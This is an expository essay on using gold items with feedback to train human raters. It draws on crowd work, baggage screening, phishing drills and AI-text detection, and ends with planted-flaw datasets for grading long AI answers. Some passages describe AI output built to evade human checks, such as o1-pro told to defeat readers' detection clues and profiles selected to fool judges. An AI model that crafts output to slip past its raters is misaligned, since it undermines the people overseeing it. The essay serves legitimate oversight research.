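Hettiachchi and colleagues studied what they call visible gold. Workers on Mechanical Turk drew boxes around the faces in photographs, each containing between 1 and 14 faces. The gold photographs looked like any others until the worker submitted their boxes. The worker then saw the correct boxes next to their own, with any missed faces and a score for each box. The score is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover, and a missed face scores zero. For example, if both boxes have an area of 100 and they overlap by 80, the total area is 120 and the score is 67%.

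Workers averaged 73.7% without gold and 75.5% when one photograph in five was gold. This 1.8-point gain can't come from the researchers removing weak workers, because they didn't block anyone and only warned workers that poor results could exclude them from future tasks. But many workers in the gold groups left after a few photographs. Hettiachchi and colleagues think the quality checks put some of them off. If so, part of the gain may come from weak workers choosing to leave.

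A later version raised the average to 79.3%. The paper's headline improvement of about 7% comes from this version and is relative; the gain over no gold was 5.6 percentage points. The later version also added bonuses, a banner with the worker's current score, extra gold after a poor result, and removal after repeated failures. The experiment can't show how much each of these contributed.

Most of the extra improvement was on photographs with many faces. The workers already knew what a face looks like, so they probably improved by searching crowded photographs more carefully. Similar care would help raters find an error that is easy to recognize but buried in a long AI answer, though it would help less when a rater has read a false claim closely and believes it.

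The experiment also gives some evidence on how long the benefit lasts within a job. Workers who saw all their gold at the beginning did as well on average as those who saw it throughout, but their quality declined as they completed more photographs, while quality stayed steady for those who kept seeing gold. Quality also held up in a version where gold appeared often at first and then only once in 20 photographs. The researchers didn't test anyone after the job ended, so the steadiness may depend on workers knowing that more checks are coming.

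#### Teaching without removal

Doroudi and colleagues came closest to isolating what workers learn from gold items. They gave workers difficult questions that typically took several web searches to answer, and removed nobody for wrong answers. One group first did two gold tasks, and after each one saw the correct answer and an expert's step-by-step solution. Other groups did the same two tasks without feedback, read the expert solutions without attempting the tasks, or checked other workers' solutions. A control group had no training. Everyone then got the same five new questions.

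| Training | Accuracy on the new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Two tasks without feedback | 54% |
| Two gold tasks, each followed by an expert solution | 51% |
| Checking two solutions by other workers | 55% |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% |

Gold items produced the smallest gain of any training, and the difference from no training was not statistically significant. Workers who practised without feedback did at least as well. Gold cost $2.44 per worker, compared with $0.20 for reading the expert solutions. It also led more workers to drop out. Only 26% of those who started in the gold group completed a test question, compared with 53% of the control group. If less able workers were more likely to leave, the true effect of gold was smaller than the gain in the table.

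Workers in the gold group did learn to avoid one mistake. Many questions required workers to find one fact and use it to look up another, and a common error was to submit the first fact as the final answer. On all four questions where this error was common, it made up a smaller share of wrong answers in the gold group than in any other group. On one question, the share was 16%, compared with 39% in the control group. But on the question without this trap, only 26% of the gold group's answers were correct, compared with 43% of the control group's.

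Doroudi and colleagues suspect that people used the expert solution only to find out what they had done wrong, and didn't study how the expert searched. Those who had answered correctly may have taken the feedback as a sign that they could try less hard. The researchers suggest asking people to compare the expert's approach with their own, but they didn't test this. For the vaccine answer, that would mean showing raters how an expert checked the emissions claim and asking them where their own check stopped.

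## Planted threats in baggage screening and practice phishing emails

Airports also test their staff with gold items. Security officers inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags, and a system called threat image projection adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to some of them. Officers find out immediately whether they caught the planted threat. Many countries require airports to use the system, and officers whose monthly scores fall too low may have to take remedial training.

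As with gold items in crowd work, the test depends on the planted items looking like real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that some projected images look unrealistic because of visual artifacts or an implausible scenario. An officer who learned to spot the artifacts could score well without getting better at recognising weapons.

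### Why people miss rare targets

Airports plant threats partly because real ones are so rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in simulated baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

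At these rates, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if half the images contained one, and three if one in a hundred did. The total falls because there are fewer targets, but each one is about four times as likely to be missed.

Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who repeatedly answer "no" correctly start ending their searches too early. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most of the misses to attention drifting from the task.

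People also seem more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a game in which players scan luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

When targets are rare, people mainly become less willing to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared performance when about half the images contained a target with performance when only 1–30% did. Rarity raised the threshold for reporting a target, c, by 1.80 standard deviations on average, and had no significant effect on sensitivity, d′. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts,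 so the true average may be lower, but it's very unlikely to be zero.

### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, short bursts of frequent targets helped, but forcing people to respond more slowly or having them search in pairs did not.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the experiment, in which people first practised on 300 luggage X-rays, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 X-rays without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a weapon. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 extra X-rays among the 1,000. Half of the X-rays in each burst contained a weapon, and people got feedback after every X-ray in the burst.

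With the bursts, people no longer missed a larger share of weapons when weapons were rare. But they also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had changed their response bias without making them better at recognising weapons.

In two later experiments, one with newly trained airport screeners and the other with cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, the bursts raised d′ as well as lowering the threshold. Chen and Howe's explanation is that rarity had reduced d′ for these images but not for those in the 2007 experiment, so there was lost sensitivity for the bursts to restore.

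The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so Chen and Howe spread planted targets throughout the task. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, which takes about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones. To keep the workload the same, they had one person search each real image instead of two, the number who read each mammogram in Australian breast screening. People became more willing to report a target, but d′ showed no convincing gain. Only 14 people did the initial searches in each of the two experiments, so Chen and Howe could easily have missed a modest gain.

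Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 images with feedback raised the hit rate on the original 250, whether the extra images came together or were spread throughout. False alarms stayed below 2.2% and didn't detectably increase, so Becker and colleagues concluded that sensitivity had improved.

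That conclusion is not very secure, because small changes in a very low false alarm rate have a large effect on d′. For example, if the hit rate rose from 60% to 70%, an increase in false alarms from 1% to 2% would cancel out the gain in d′. A later eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues provides better evidence. Planted targets made people look more at shapes resembling those targets, but did not make them more willing to call a shape a target.

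This also limits how much planting one kind of target helps people find another. When students had to look for both T and O, planted targets helped mainly with the letter that was planted more often. Wolfe and colleagues similarly found in 2007 that people found a rare tool more often when another tool was common, but putting a water bottle in 44% of the images didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

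Ordinary practice can raise sensitivity, but what people learn may be just as narrow. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had volunteers search X-rays of cluttered bags for knives over five sessions. The volunteers' d′ rose because they got better at recognising knives when they looked at them, but they didn't get better at scanning the bags. According to a University of Illinois summary of the research, screeners need to train on a variety of weapons and may need continuing education to prepare for new ones.

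### Graders who see mostly correct answers

A rater who grades a good AI model sees mostly correct answers, much as a baggage screener sees mostly harmless bags. If the low-prevalence effect applies to grading too, the rater will approve a growing share of the wrong answers as the model improves.

Raising the threshold is sensible for a rater whose only aim is to be right as often as possible. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, and impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, the threshold that produces the most correct verdicts is

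c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

A rater with a d′ of 2 who uses the threshold that maximizes overall accuracy catches 84% of wrong answers when half of all answers are wrong, 46% when a tenth are wrong and 10% when one in a hundred is wrong. An employer who scores raters by overall accuracy on mostly correct answers therefore rewards them for approving almost everything.

Feedback can make this worse. In the studies Caruso and colleagues pooled, the threshold rose more when people got feedback after every image, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there was no target. So if gold items contain as few errors as the ordinary work, explaining the result of each one could teach raters to expect no errors. Product raters on CrowdFlower learned a similar expectation from gold items that resembled their data.

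The employer could instead make flawed answers far more common among the gold items than in real work. This should keep raters' threshold for rejecting an answer low, but, like a warning that answers are often deceptive, it would probably also make them reject more correct answers. The mix of errors matters too, because gold items that mostly contain false citations may do little to help raters catch arithmetic mistakes.

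The low-prevalence effect may be weaker, or even reversed, for raters who get no feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) had 803 people judge whether skin lesions were melanomas. With feedback, they missed more melanomas when 20% of the lesions were melanomas than when 50% were. Without feedback, they missed fewer at 20% than at 50%, but the difference was not significant.

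Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include more borderline items in it. By the same process, raters who seldom see a serious error might start to flag trivial ones. Raters of AI answers mostly work without feedback, so an employer would have to measure whether they are becoming stricter or more lenient.

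### Practice phishing emails

A phishing email is disguised as a message from a trustworthy sender to get the reader to click a link or hand over a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones as a drill. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page with a notice that the email was a test and a short lesson. Security researchers call this embedded training.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of these drills at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The organisation randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each person one fake email a month. It used ten different emails, which employees received in different orders.

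Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a lesson, which was either a page to read or an interactive exercise with questions. Each came in a generic version and a version about the email the employee had just fallen for.

Training reduced the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points, but the choice of email affected clicking far more. After adjustment for differences such as which email people received, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in the trained groups.

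| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training made almost no difference to how many employees clicked on the most successful email, which was about vacation policy. Many employees who avoided the early emails clicked on a later one. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

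UC San Diego Health also requires all employees to take an online security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people clicked between those who had taken it recently and those who had taken it long ago. The comparison therefore showed no sign of a benefit that fades over the year, but it could have missed a lasting one, because everyone has to take the course and there was no untrained group. Ho and colleagues had expected the benefit to fade because, in earlier studies, people scored better on security quizzes straight after training but lost the gain within about five months, or in one study within a month.

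### Why the drills taught so little

Employees completed only 24% of the lessons and closed the page immediately in 37–51% of cases, depending on the type of lesson. They completed later lessons about as often as first ones, so they weren't getting tired of repeated training.

The design also gave lessons only to employees who clicked, so roughly nine in ten people in the trained groups had never seen one after the first month, and over 40% still hadn't by the end. The 1.7-point difference is therefore the effect of running the programme, and the effect of studying a lesson could be larger.

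There is some evidence that interactive lessons help. Among employees assigned to them, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later practice phishing email than those who hadn't. The employees who completed a lesson may have been more careful to begin with, but careful employees would presumably also complete the lessons that only required reading, and employees who completed one of those did no better than employees who completed none. Employees who completed several reading lessons did worse.

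An earlier trial had even less favourable results. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) tested more than 14,000 employees of another organisation over 15 months. Embedded training didn't make them more resistant to phishing and may have made them more susceptible.

In a later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and different colleagues did find a small benefit from compulsory training, but it worked no better than emails warning employees of the consequences of failing another test. They concluded that drills work by reminding people of the threat, and that phishing is a problem of attention more than of knowledge, even for the most susceptible employees.

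These trials also can't show whether employees got better at recognizing fake emails or just became more suspicious of all emails. A click on a fake email is a miss, but clicks don't show how often employees ignore or report genuine emails, which would be false alarms. The small improvement at UC San Diego Health could come entirely from people clicking on fewer links of every kind.

### A more favourable result

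*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a field experiment that Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher published in 2017, with 355 students, faculty and staff at a university. Some participants learned rules for recognising phishing. Others received mindfulness training, which encouraged them to pause and think about what a message was asking them to do. Ten days later, the researchers sent a fake email asking for university login details. People who had received the mindfulness training were less likely to fall for it than those who had learned more rules or had no training.

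This experiment had a control group, so an easier test email can't explain the difference. Timing may explain part of it, because Jensen and colleagues trained people before the test instead of waiting for them to click, and tested them only ten days later. The training content was also different, and if phishing is mainly a problem of attention, a habit of pausing may be more useful than a list of warning signs. But one test email can't show whether the habit lasts for months or works against a lure as effective as the one about vacation policy.

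Some other favourable results come from studies without a control group. Several employers saw clicks fall over a series of drills and credited the training, but the fall could reflect differences between the emails. In Ho and colleagues' control group, 31.0% of people clicked on the vacation email and 1.6% on the Outlook password email. An employer who sent the vacation email first and the Outlook email later would have seen a large drop in clicks without any training.

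Siadati and colleagues tried to deal with this problem in 2017, using eight months of phishing drills at a company with 19,000 employees. They had no randomised control group, so they estimated the effect of training with a statistical model and concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive emails. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial, because the people who received more lessons were those who had clicked more often, and they may differ from their colleagues in ways the model doesn't capture.

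Laboratory studies have also been mostly favourable, but their volunteers had agreed to spend time on the training. People in one study trained for 15 minutes, whereas more than half of the lessons at UC San Diego Health ended within ten seconds.

### How far phishing resembles grading AI answers

Phishing drills are the closest thing to a long-running field test of training people to spot messages written to deceive them. Like a convincing wrong answer, a phishing email looks legitimate and arrives among many that are. Some phishing emails fool far more people than others, and the same is probably true of wrong answers. Raters could therefore improve on average and still approve the most convincing wrong answers almost as often as before.

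Raters might learn considerably more from practice items than employees at UC San Diego Health learned from practice phishing emails, because judging answers is a rater's job. An employer can pay raters to study a lesson properly and can give them dozens of practice items in a day. The employees, who read email in order to do other work, received eight practice emails in eight months.

Raters may also have more to learn than employees do. An employee who pauses can often tell from the sender or the link that an email is suspicious, without knowing anything about vacation policy. A rater who pauses over the vaccine answer still needs to find out whether vaccine production causes significant emissions, so a reminder to be careful would help only if the rater also knew how to check. Ho and colleagues recommend technical protections against phishing, such as password managers that fill in a password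 only on the correct website, but there is no equally simple safeguard against a false claim.

The drills were probably also easier than grading because a model trained on raters' verdicts adapts to what those raters approve. UC San Diego Health took its fake emails from a security company's library, and nobody rewrote them to fool employees who had learned from the previous one.

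## Teaching people to recognise machine-written text

Practice items are easy to make when the task is to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, because the researcher already knows which texts were copied from human sources and which were generated. Several teams have used such items to test whether people can learn to recognise AI writing, and two of the main experiments seem to contradict each other.

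### Short lessons for crowd workers

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge five short texts each (stories, local news articles or recipes). Workers rated each text on a four-point scale from definitely human-written to definitely machine-written and gave a reason.

The 780 workers who had no training judged whether texts were written by a human or a machine. Half of them saw human texts mixed with texts from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and were right 57.9% of the time. The other half saw human texts mixed with texts from GPT-3, its much larger successor, and were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

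Another 1,170 workers had one of three short lessons before judging the GPT-3 texts. Some read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Others practised on three examples, and after each one saw the right answer with a short explanation. One explanation pointed out that a machine-written story about a man sitting in a nameless place repeats itself and never develops. The remaining workers saw the same examples, each beside a text with the same opening but from the other source, human or machine, and had to pick the machine-written one.

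| Lesson | Accuracy | Machine-written texts recognised | Human texts mistaken for machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% |
| Three examples | 55% | 50% | 39% |
| Three paired examples | 53% | 50% | 45% |

The last column is an estimate from the other published figures, assuming that exactly half the texts were machine-written.

Only the lesson with three single examples raised overall accuracy significantly, and its gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes alone. However, each of those comparisons had only 130 workers per group, who judged five texts each, so it would probably have missed a gain of five points.

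Part of the change came from workers becoming more suspicious of all the texts. Untrained workers called about 65% of the texts human. The paired examples helped workers recognise 15 percentage points more of the machine-written texts, but also led them to mistake 10 points more of the human texts for machine-written ones. The single examples worked better, raising correct detections by a similar amount and false alarms by only about four points. They also made workers more confident, and the share of "definitely" answers rose from about 50% to 65%, much more than accuracy did.

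Clark and colleagues also sorted the reasons that untrained workers gave in 150 responses. Of these reasons, 47% concerned form, such as grammar, spelling and style, and 25% concerned content. The rest were beliefs about what machines can do. One worker took a missing Oxford comma as a sign of a human author, and another was sure that robots know nothing about love. After the lesson with single examples, 50% of the reasons concerned content and 33% concerned form. The lesson changed what workers looked at far more than it changed their accuracy.

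These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The experiment took place before ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly read anything written by a language model, and many of the workers still expected machines to write badly.

### Feedback after every pair

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, got a more encouraging result from 254 native Czech speakers, most of them young and university-educated. Participants saw two passages of about 100 words side by side, both continuing the same Czech text. The original author wrote one, and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model told to match the style, wrote the other. Participants chose the passage that was easier to read and the one they thought a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

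Each participant judged 17 scored pairs of passages, plus three pairs that checked whether they were paying attention. A randomly chosen group learned after each pair which passage was which. The others saw only their overall results at the end. The feedback included no explanation or advice.

People who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. The group without feedback didn't improve during the session. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair. At that rate, someone who started at 55% would reach about 74% after 16 more pairs. The actual curve is jagged because each point is based on few answers, but the feedback group was consistently ahead in the second half of the session.

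Average confidence was about the same with feedback (4.2) as without it (4.3), but feedback changed how well confidence matched accuracy. People without feedback were least accurate when they gave the top confidence rating, and were right less than half the time. People with feedback were much more accurate at that rating, although the link between confidence and accuracy within their group was not statistically significant.

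At first, participants tended to assume that the more readable passage was human, even though they found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. If they had always called the passage they found harder to read human, they would have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than the feedback group's average.

Several people in the group without feedback were wrong most of the time, which takes as much ability to tell the passages apart as being right most of the time. They only needed to learn that they had the rule backwards, which may be why feedback worked so quickly, even without explanations. Participants with feedback also relied much less than those without it on the expectation that AI writing is static and formal.

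### Why the results differ

Some of the difference comes from showing texts in pairs. A reader who has both texts can compare them, and a tendency to answer "human" does no harm because one of the two is always human-written. Under the standard formulas of signal detection theory, someone who is right on 65% of pairs would be right on about 61% of single texts, and someone right on 55% of pairs would be right on about 54%. The benefit of feedback in the Czech experiment would then be about seven points, compared with five for Clark and colleagues' single examples. The gain was probably larger by the end, because the seven points are an average that includes the early pairs, but the two results are still closer than they look.

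Pairs help only if the texts differ visibly. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 native speakers of nine languages, all of whom worked or studied in language technology. Their accuracy averaged 87.6%, mostly on pairs, but was 50.7% on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia texts.

The Czech participants also had more practice, with 20 pairs instead of three examples. Practice alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the group without feedback judged just as many pairs and didn't improve. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged an average of about 43 texts each. They were right about 59% of the time and barely improved with practice.

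*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that people improved over their first 15 to 20 news items and got worse after about 30. This is weak evidence of learning because about 98% of the items were machine-written, so people who only became more suspicious would have seemed to improve. The published numbers are also inconsistent. The paper reports 2,318 judgments, but 1,054 participants who each judged at least five items would have produced more than 5,000.

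Feedback on every item isn't always enough. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 1,000 people to judge whether freelancers' profiles were machine-written. Each person judged 12 profiles, and half of the participants were told after every answer whether they were right. Those who got feedback were right 51.2% of the time, no better than those who didn't.

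In *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), students played a game in which they tried to spot the sentence where a human text turned into a machine-written one. They all saw the answer after each round. Only the group that got a detailed guide and earned course credit according to their scores improved with practice. The other group got basic instructions and a fixed amount of credit. Since the same group got both the guide and the incentive, the experiment can't show which mattered. The groups were also two sections of a course, so the students may have differed to begin with.

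Perhaps the most important difference is how much there was to learn. Jakesch and colleagues had further trained GPT-3 on 37,450 real profiles, so its profiles closely resembled human ones. Their participants also held mistaken beliefs, such as taking grammatical problems as a sign of AI when these were more common in the human profiles. But correcting such beliefs would not have helped much. The researchers estimate that a rule based only on the useful signs, nonsense and repetition, would have been right 58.8% of the time. In the Czech experiment, people could have reached about 70% accuracy using readability alone, and after each wrong answer they could see both passages with the correct labels.

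This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it by varying the format, the amount of practice and the strength of the clues separately.

### People who use chatbots for writing

The best results come from people who had no formal training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words, judge whether a person or a machine had written each one, and explain their judgement. Four freelancers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing recognised 57% of the GPT-4o articles, but also called 52% of the human ones machine-written. Five who often used chatbots for writing and editing recognised 93% of the GPT-4o articles and mislabelled about 3% of the human ones.

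The five readers then judged four other sets of articles. The first came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second contained GPT-4o articles that had been paraphrased, a common way to evade detection software. The third came from o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model released during the study. For the last set, Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro the readers' own lists of clues and told it to write articles that would get past someone using them.

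| Share of AI articles recognised | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding the clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Reader 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| Reader 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| Reader 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reader 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Majority of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

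Paraphrasing made little difference. The words most typical of AI often remained, and the readers also noticed quotations that always had the same format. The majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

Individual readers were less reliable when the model changed. Reader 2 had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that AI overuses. On the Claude set, this reader missed 20% of the AI articles and called 30% of the human ones machine-written. Reader 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, but o1-pro used both. The majority vote stayed accurate because the five readers relied on different clues. One noticed that people in AI articles were often called Emily or Sarah, and another checked whether the quotations sounded natural.

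This study can't show that using chatbots teaches people to recognise their writing. Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader in their first group of five, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. These people may have been unusually attentive to language before they ever used a chatbot. In the Czech experiment, people who used AI more often did no better than others. That doesn't rule out a benefit from editing AI text for a living, because participants were asked only how often they used AI, and the passages were much shorter.

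Knowing a subject well doesn't seem to be enough to recognise machine-written text. In one study covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers correctly identified only 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human-written ones.

### Later days and newer models

Neither Clark and colleagues nor Milička and colleagues tested people again on a later day, so it's unclear whether the Czech participants would have kept their advantage even for a week. Neither experiment tested whether the training carried over to text from another model. The Czech participants may have learned how GPT-4o continues Czech texts, and the same rule could mislead them about text from a model with a less readable style.

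Russell and colleagues' results are the closest thing to a transfer test. They suggest that a group of skilled readers can recognise text from a new model even when one member almost completely fails to. Reader 3 had no feedback, so could not discover the problem. Regular gold items from the newest model would have revealed and might have corrected it.

Machine-written texts are even harder to recognise when they are selected to exploit people's beliefs about human writing. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict which profiles people would take for human, then used them to select from a large number of AI-written profiles. New participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of human-written profiles. These participants were untrained, but a developer could use the same method with trained people's judgments.

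### Authorship and truth

A rater could recognise AI writing perfectly and still be unable to tell which AI answers were wrong. When a model wrote every answer, a rater who flags whatever sounds like AI will flag them all, correct or not. The vaccine answer may sound like a chatbot's, but so would a correct answer to the same question.

The training experiments mostly didn't address whether the text was true. Milička and colleagues told GPT-4o that its passages didn't need to be factually correct, and participants got no feedback on whether they were. Russell and colleagues didn't investigate accuracy because it didn't seem to be an important clue for their readers. Some evidence suggests that spotting false content and spotting AI authorship respond differently to practice. In *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl report that people became worse at spotting fake news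 as they judged more items, while their ability to spot AI authorship stayed fairly stable.

Learning to spot AI text could even make grading worse. A rater who has learned that the more readable passage is usually the machine's might start to mark down clear answers, even though clarity doesn't make an answer more likely to be false.

The training method may be more useful to raters than the skill of recognising machine-written text. Some raters wrongly take a long list of references as a sign of quality, much as the Czech participants took readability as a sign of a human author. Practice items with immediate feedback might correct that belief too, if they include wrong answers with many references and right answers with few or none. But a rater who stops trusting long reference lists still has to open the references and check whether they support the answer.

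## Known flaws and feedback for graders of long AI answers

Software can turn a business listing into a gold item by changing the city. Making a gold item from a proof, a computer program or a medical explanation takes far more work, because each step depends on earlier ones and few people can tell whether every step is right.

### Building a long gold item

1. Start with a solution that experts have verified.
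2. Change one step so that it is wrong. (Another option is to find an answer in which a model made its own mistake, and ask experts to identify it.)
3. Make the later steps follow from the error, so that a contradiction doesn't give it away.
4. Record where the error is and why it is wrong.
5. Ask the rater whether the answer is correct and, if not, where it goes wrong.

Ideally, an answer with a planted error contains no other errors. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), researchers planted errors in 42 otherwise correct pieces of AI reasoning and checked by hand that each contained only one. Checking is harder with longer answers. If experts overlook an error in 1% of sentences, a 50-sentence answer has about a 40% chance of containing at least one they missed. A rater who found such an error would seem to have raised a false alarm.

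Asking raters to locate the error makes it harder to score well by calling every answer wrong. If an answer has ten steps and one is wrong, a rater who picks a step at random will be right one time in ten.

### Five sets of flawed answers

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five sets of long answers with known errors, made to test ways of helping people or weaker AI models check the work of stronger models. Raters could also train on these answers.

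| Dataset | Subject | Source of the errors | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4 altered correct solutions | The researchers |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Advanced biology, chemistry and physics | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them | 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs |
| Python650 | Programming problems | GPT-4 put bugs into working programs and wrote arguments for and against each program | Two programmers per problem |
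| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians per question |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language | Two models argued for both the right and the wrong answer | Two or three specialists per sentence |

Convincing flaws can take a lot of work to produce. For the science set, Recchia and colleagues asked the specialists for errors that would fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the internet. Each solution also needed a clear first error that other experts would agree on. The specialists changed 165 of GPT-4's 198 drafts. For 19 questions, the researchers changed the answer options, usually because the specialists couldn't make a good enough case for any of the existing wrong ones.

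One item from Python650 asks for a program that reads the heights of ten mountains and prints the top three in descending order. The proposed program does the following:

1. It reads the ten heights.
2. It sorts them from highest to lowest.
3. It goes through the first three. If a height is the same as the one before it, the program skips it. Otherwise, the program prints it.

An AI wrote an argument that the program solves the problem, and its description of these steps is accurate. According to the argument, skipping repeated heights seems unnecessary, since the task doesn't ask for unique heights, but doesn't affect whether the program is correct.

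The program fails whenever two of the top three mountains are equally high. If the heights are 900, 900 and 800 metres, it prints only 900 and 800. Both programmers who checked the argument traced the error to the claim that the skipping is harmless. One added that someone who saw only 900 and 800 couldn't tell which height belonged to two mountains.

The argument is convincing partly because the fault is mentioned and then dismissed. A rater could catch the error by trying an example with two equal heights, a habit that would also help with other programs.

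### Right verdicts without the right error

People can often tell that an answer is wrong without finding the recorded error. When programmers judged whether arguments like this one were sound, they agreed with the answer key 92% of the time, but their explanations matched the recorded error for only 60% of the flawed arguments. Some of the gap may come from differences in wording, because an AI model decided whether two explanations described the same error.

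Clinicians did much worse on the medical answers, which Recchia and colleagues had chosen so that most were wrong. Working alone, clinicians flagged 44% of the flawed answers and 8% of the correct ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about 0.8, so they could partly distinguish flawed answers from correct ones but had a strong tendency to approve both. They identified the recorded error in only 34% of the flawed answers.

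Limited evidence suggests that a warning could reduce this tendency. Partway through building the medical set, the researchers told the clinicians checking it that the model got only 20% of such questions right. One clinician, who checked every question, then chose the official answer 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other clinicians' results barely changed. The researchers didn't randomise the warning, so the improvement could also have come from practice or easier questions.

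### When the key is wrong

Neither clinician chose the official answer for 97 of the 319 medical questions. The questions may have been hard, some of the official answers may have been wrong, or the clinicians, who had mostly trained in the UK, may have followed different standards from the American exam. Recchia and colleagues marked these questions as unreliable and left them out of their tests. Leaving them out makes the answer key more reliable but, as on CrowdFlower, may also remove useful practice items.

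Programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that gave the right verdict on a program. If an employer used these flawed arguments as examples of correct answers, raters would lose points for noticing real faults. For roughly a fifth of the sentences in the law and surgery sets, the specialists disagreed about whether the sentence was flawed. An employer could leave those sentences out of the scoring.

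People who agree that a solution is wrong may still disagree about where it first goes wrong. For the 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model, the correct and flawed solutions together and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the recorded error for 79% of the science solutions and about 90% of the mathematics ones. A scoring system that accepts only one location would therefore mark some reasonable answers wrong.

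### Planted errors and natural ones

OpenAI had already used planted errors on a large scale. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors explained each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. They also had to check that an AI reviewer missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

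McAleese and colleagues mainly wanted to train CriticGPT, a model that points out problems in code, but they also asked human contractors to review code with inserted bugs and code with natural ones. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. They had more trouble catching the inserted bugs, which were also more severe on average.

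This doesn't mean that planted errors are generally harder to find. An earlier rater had already noticed the natural bugs in the comparison, so they were probably easier than average. The comparison left out the natural errors that raters approve, which are the ones they most need to learn about.

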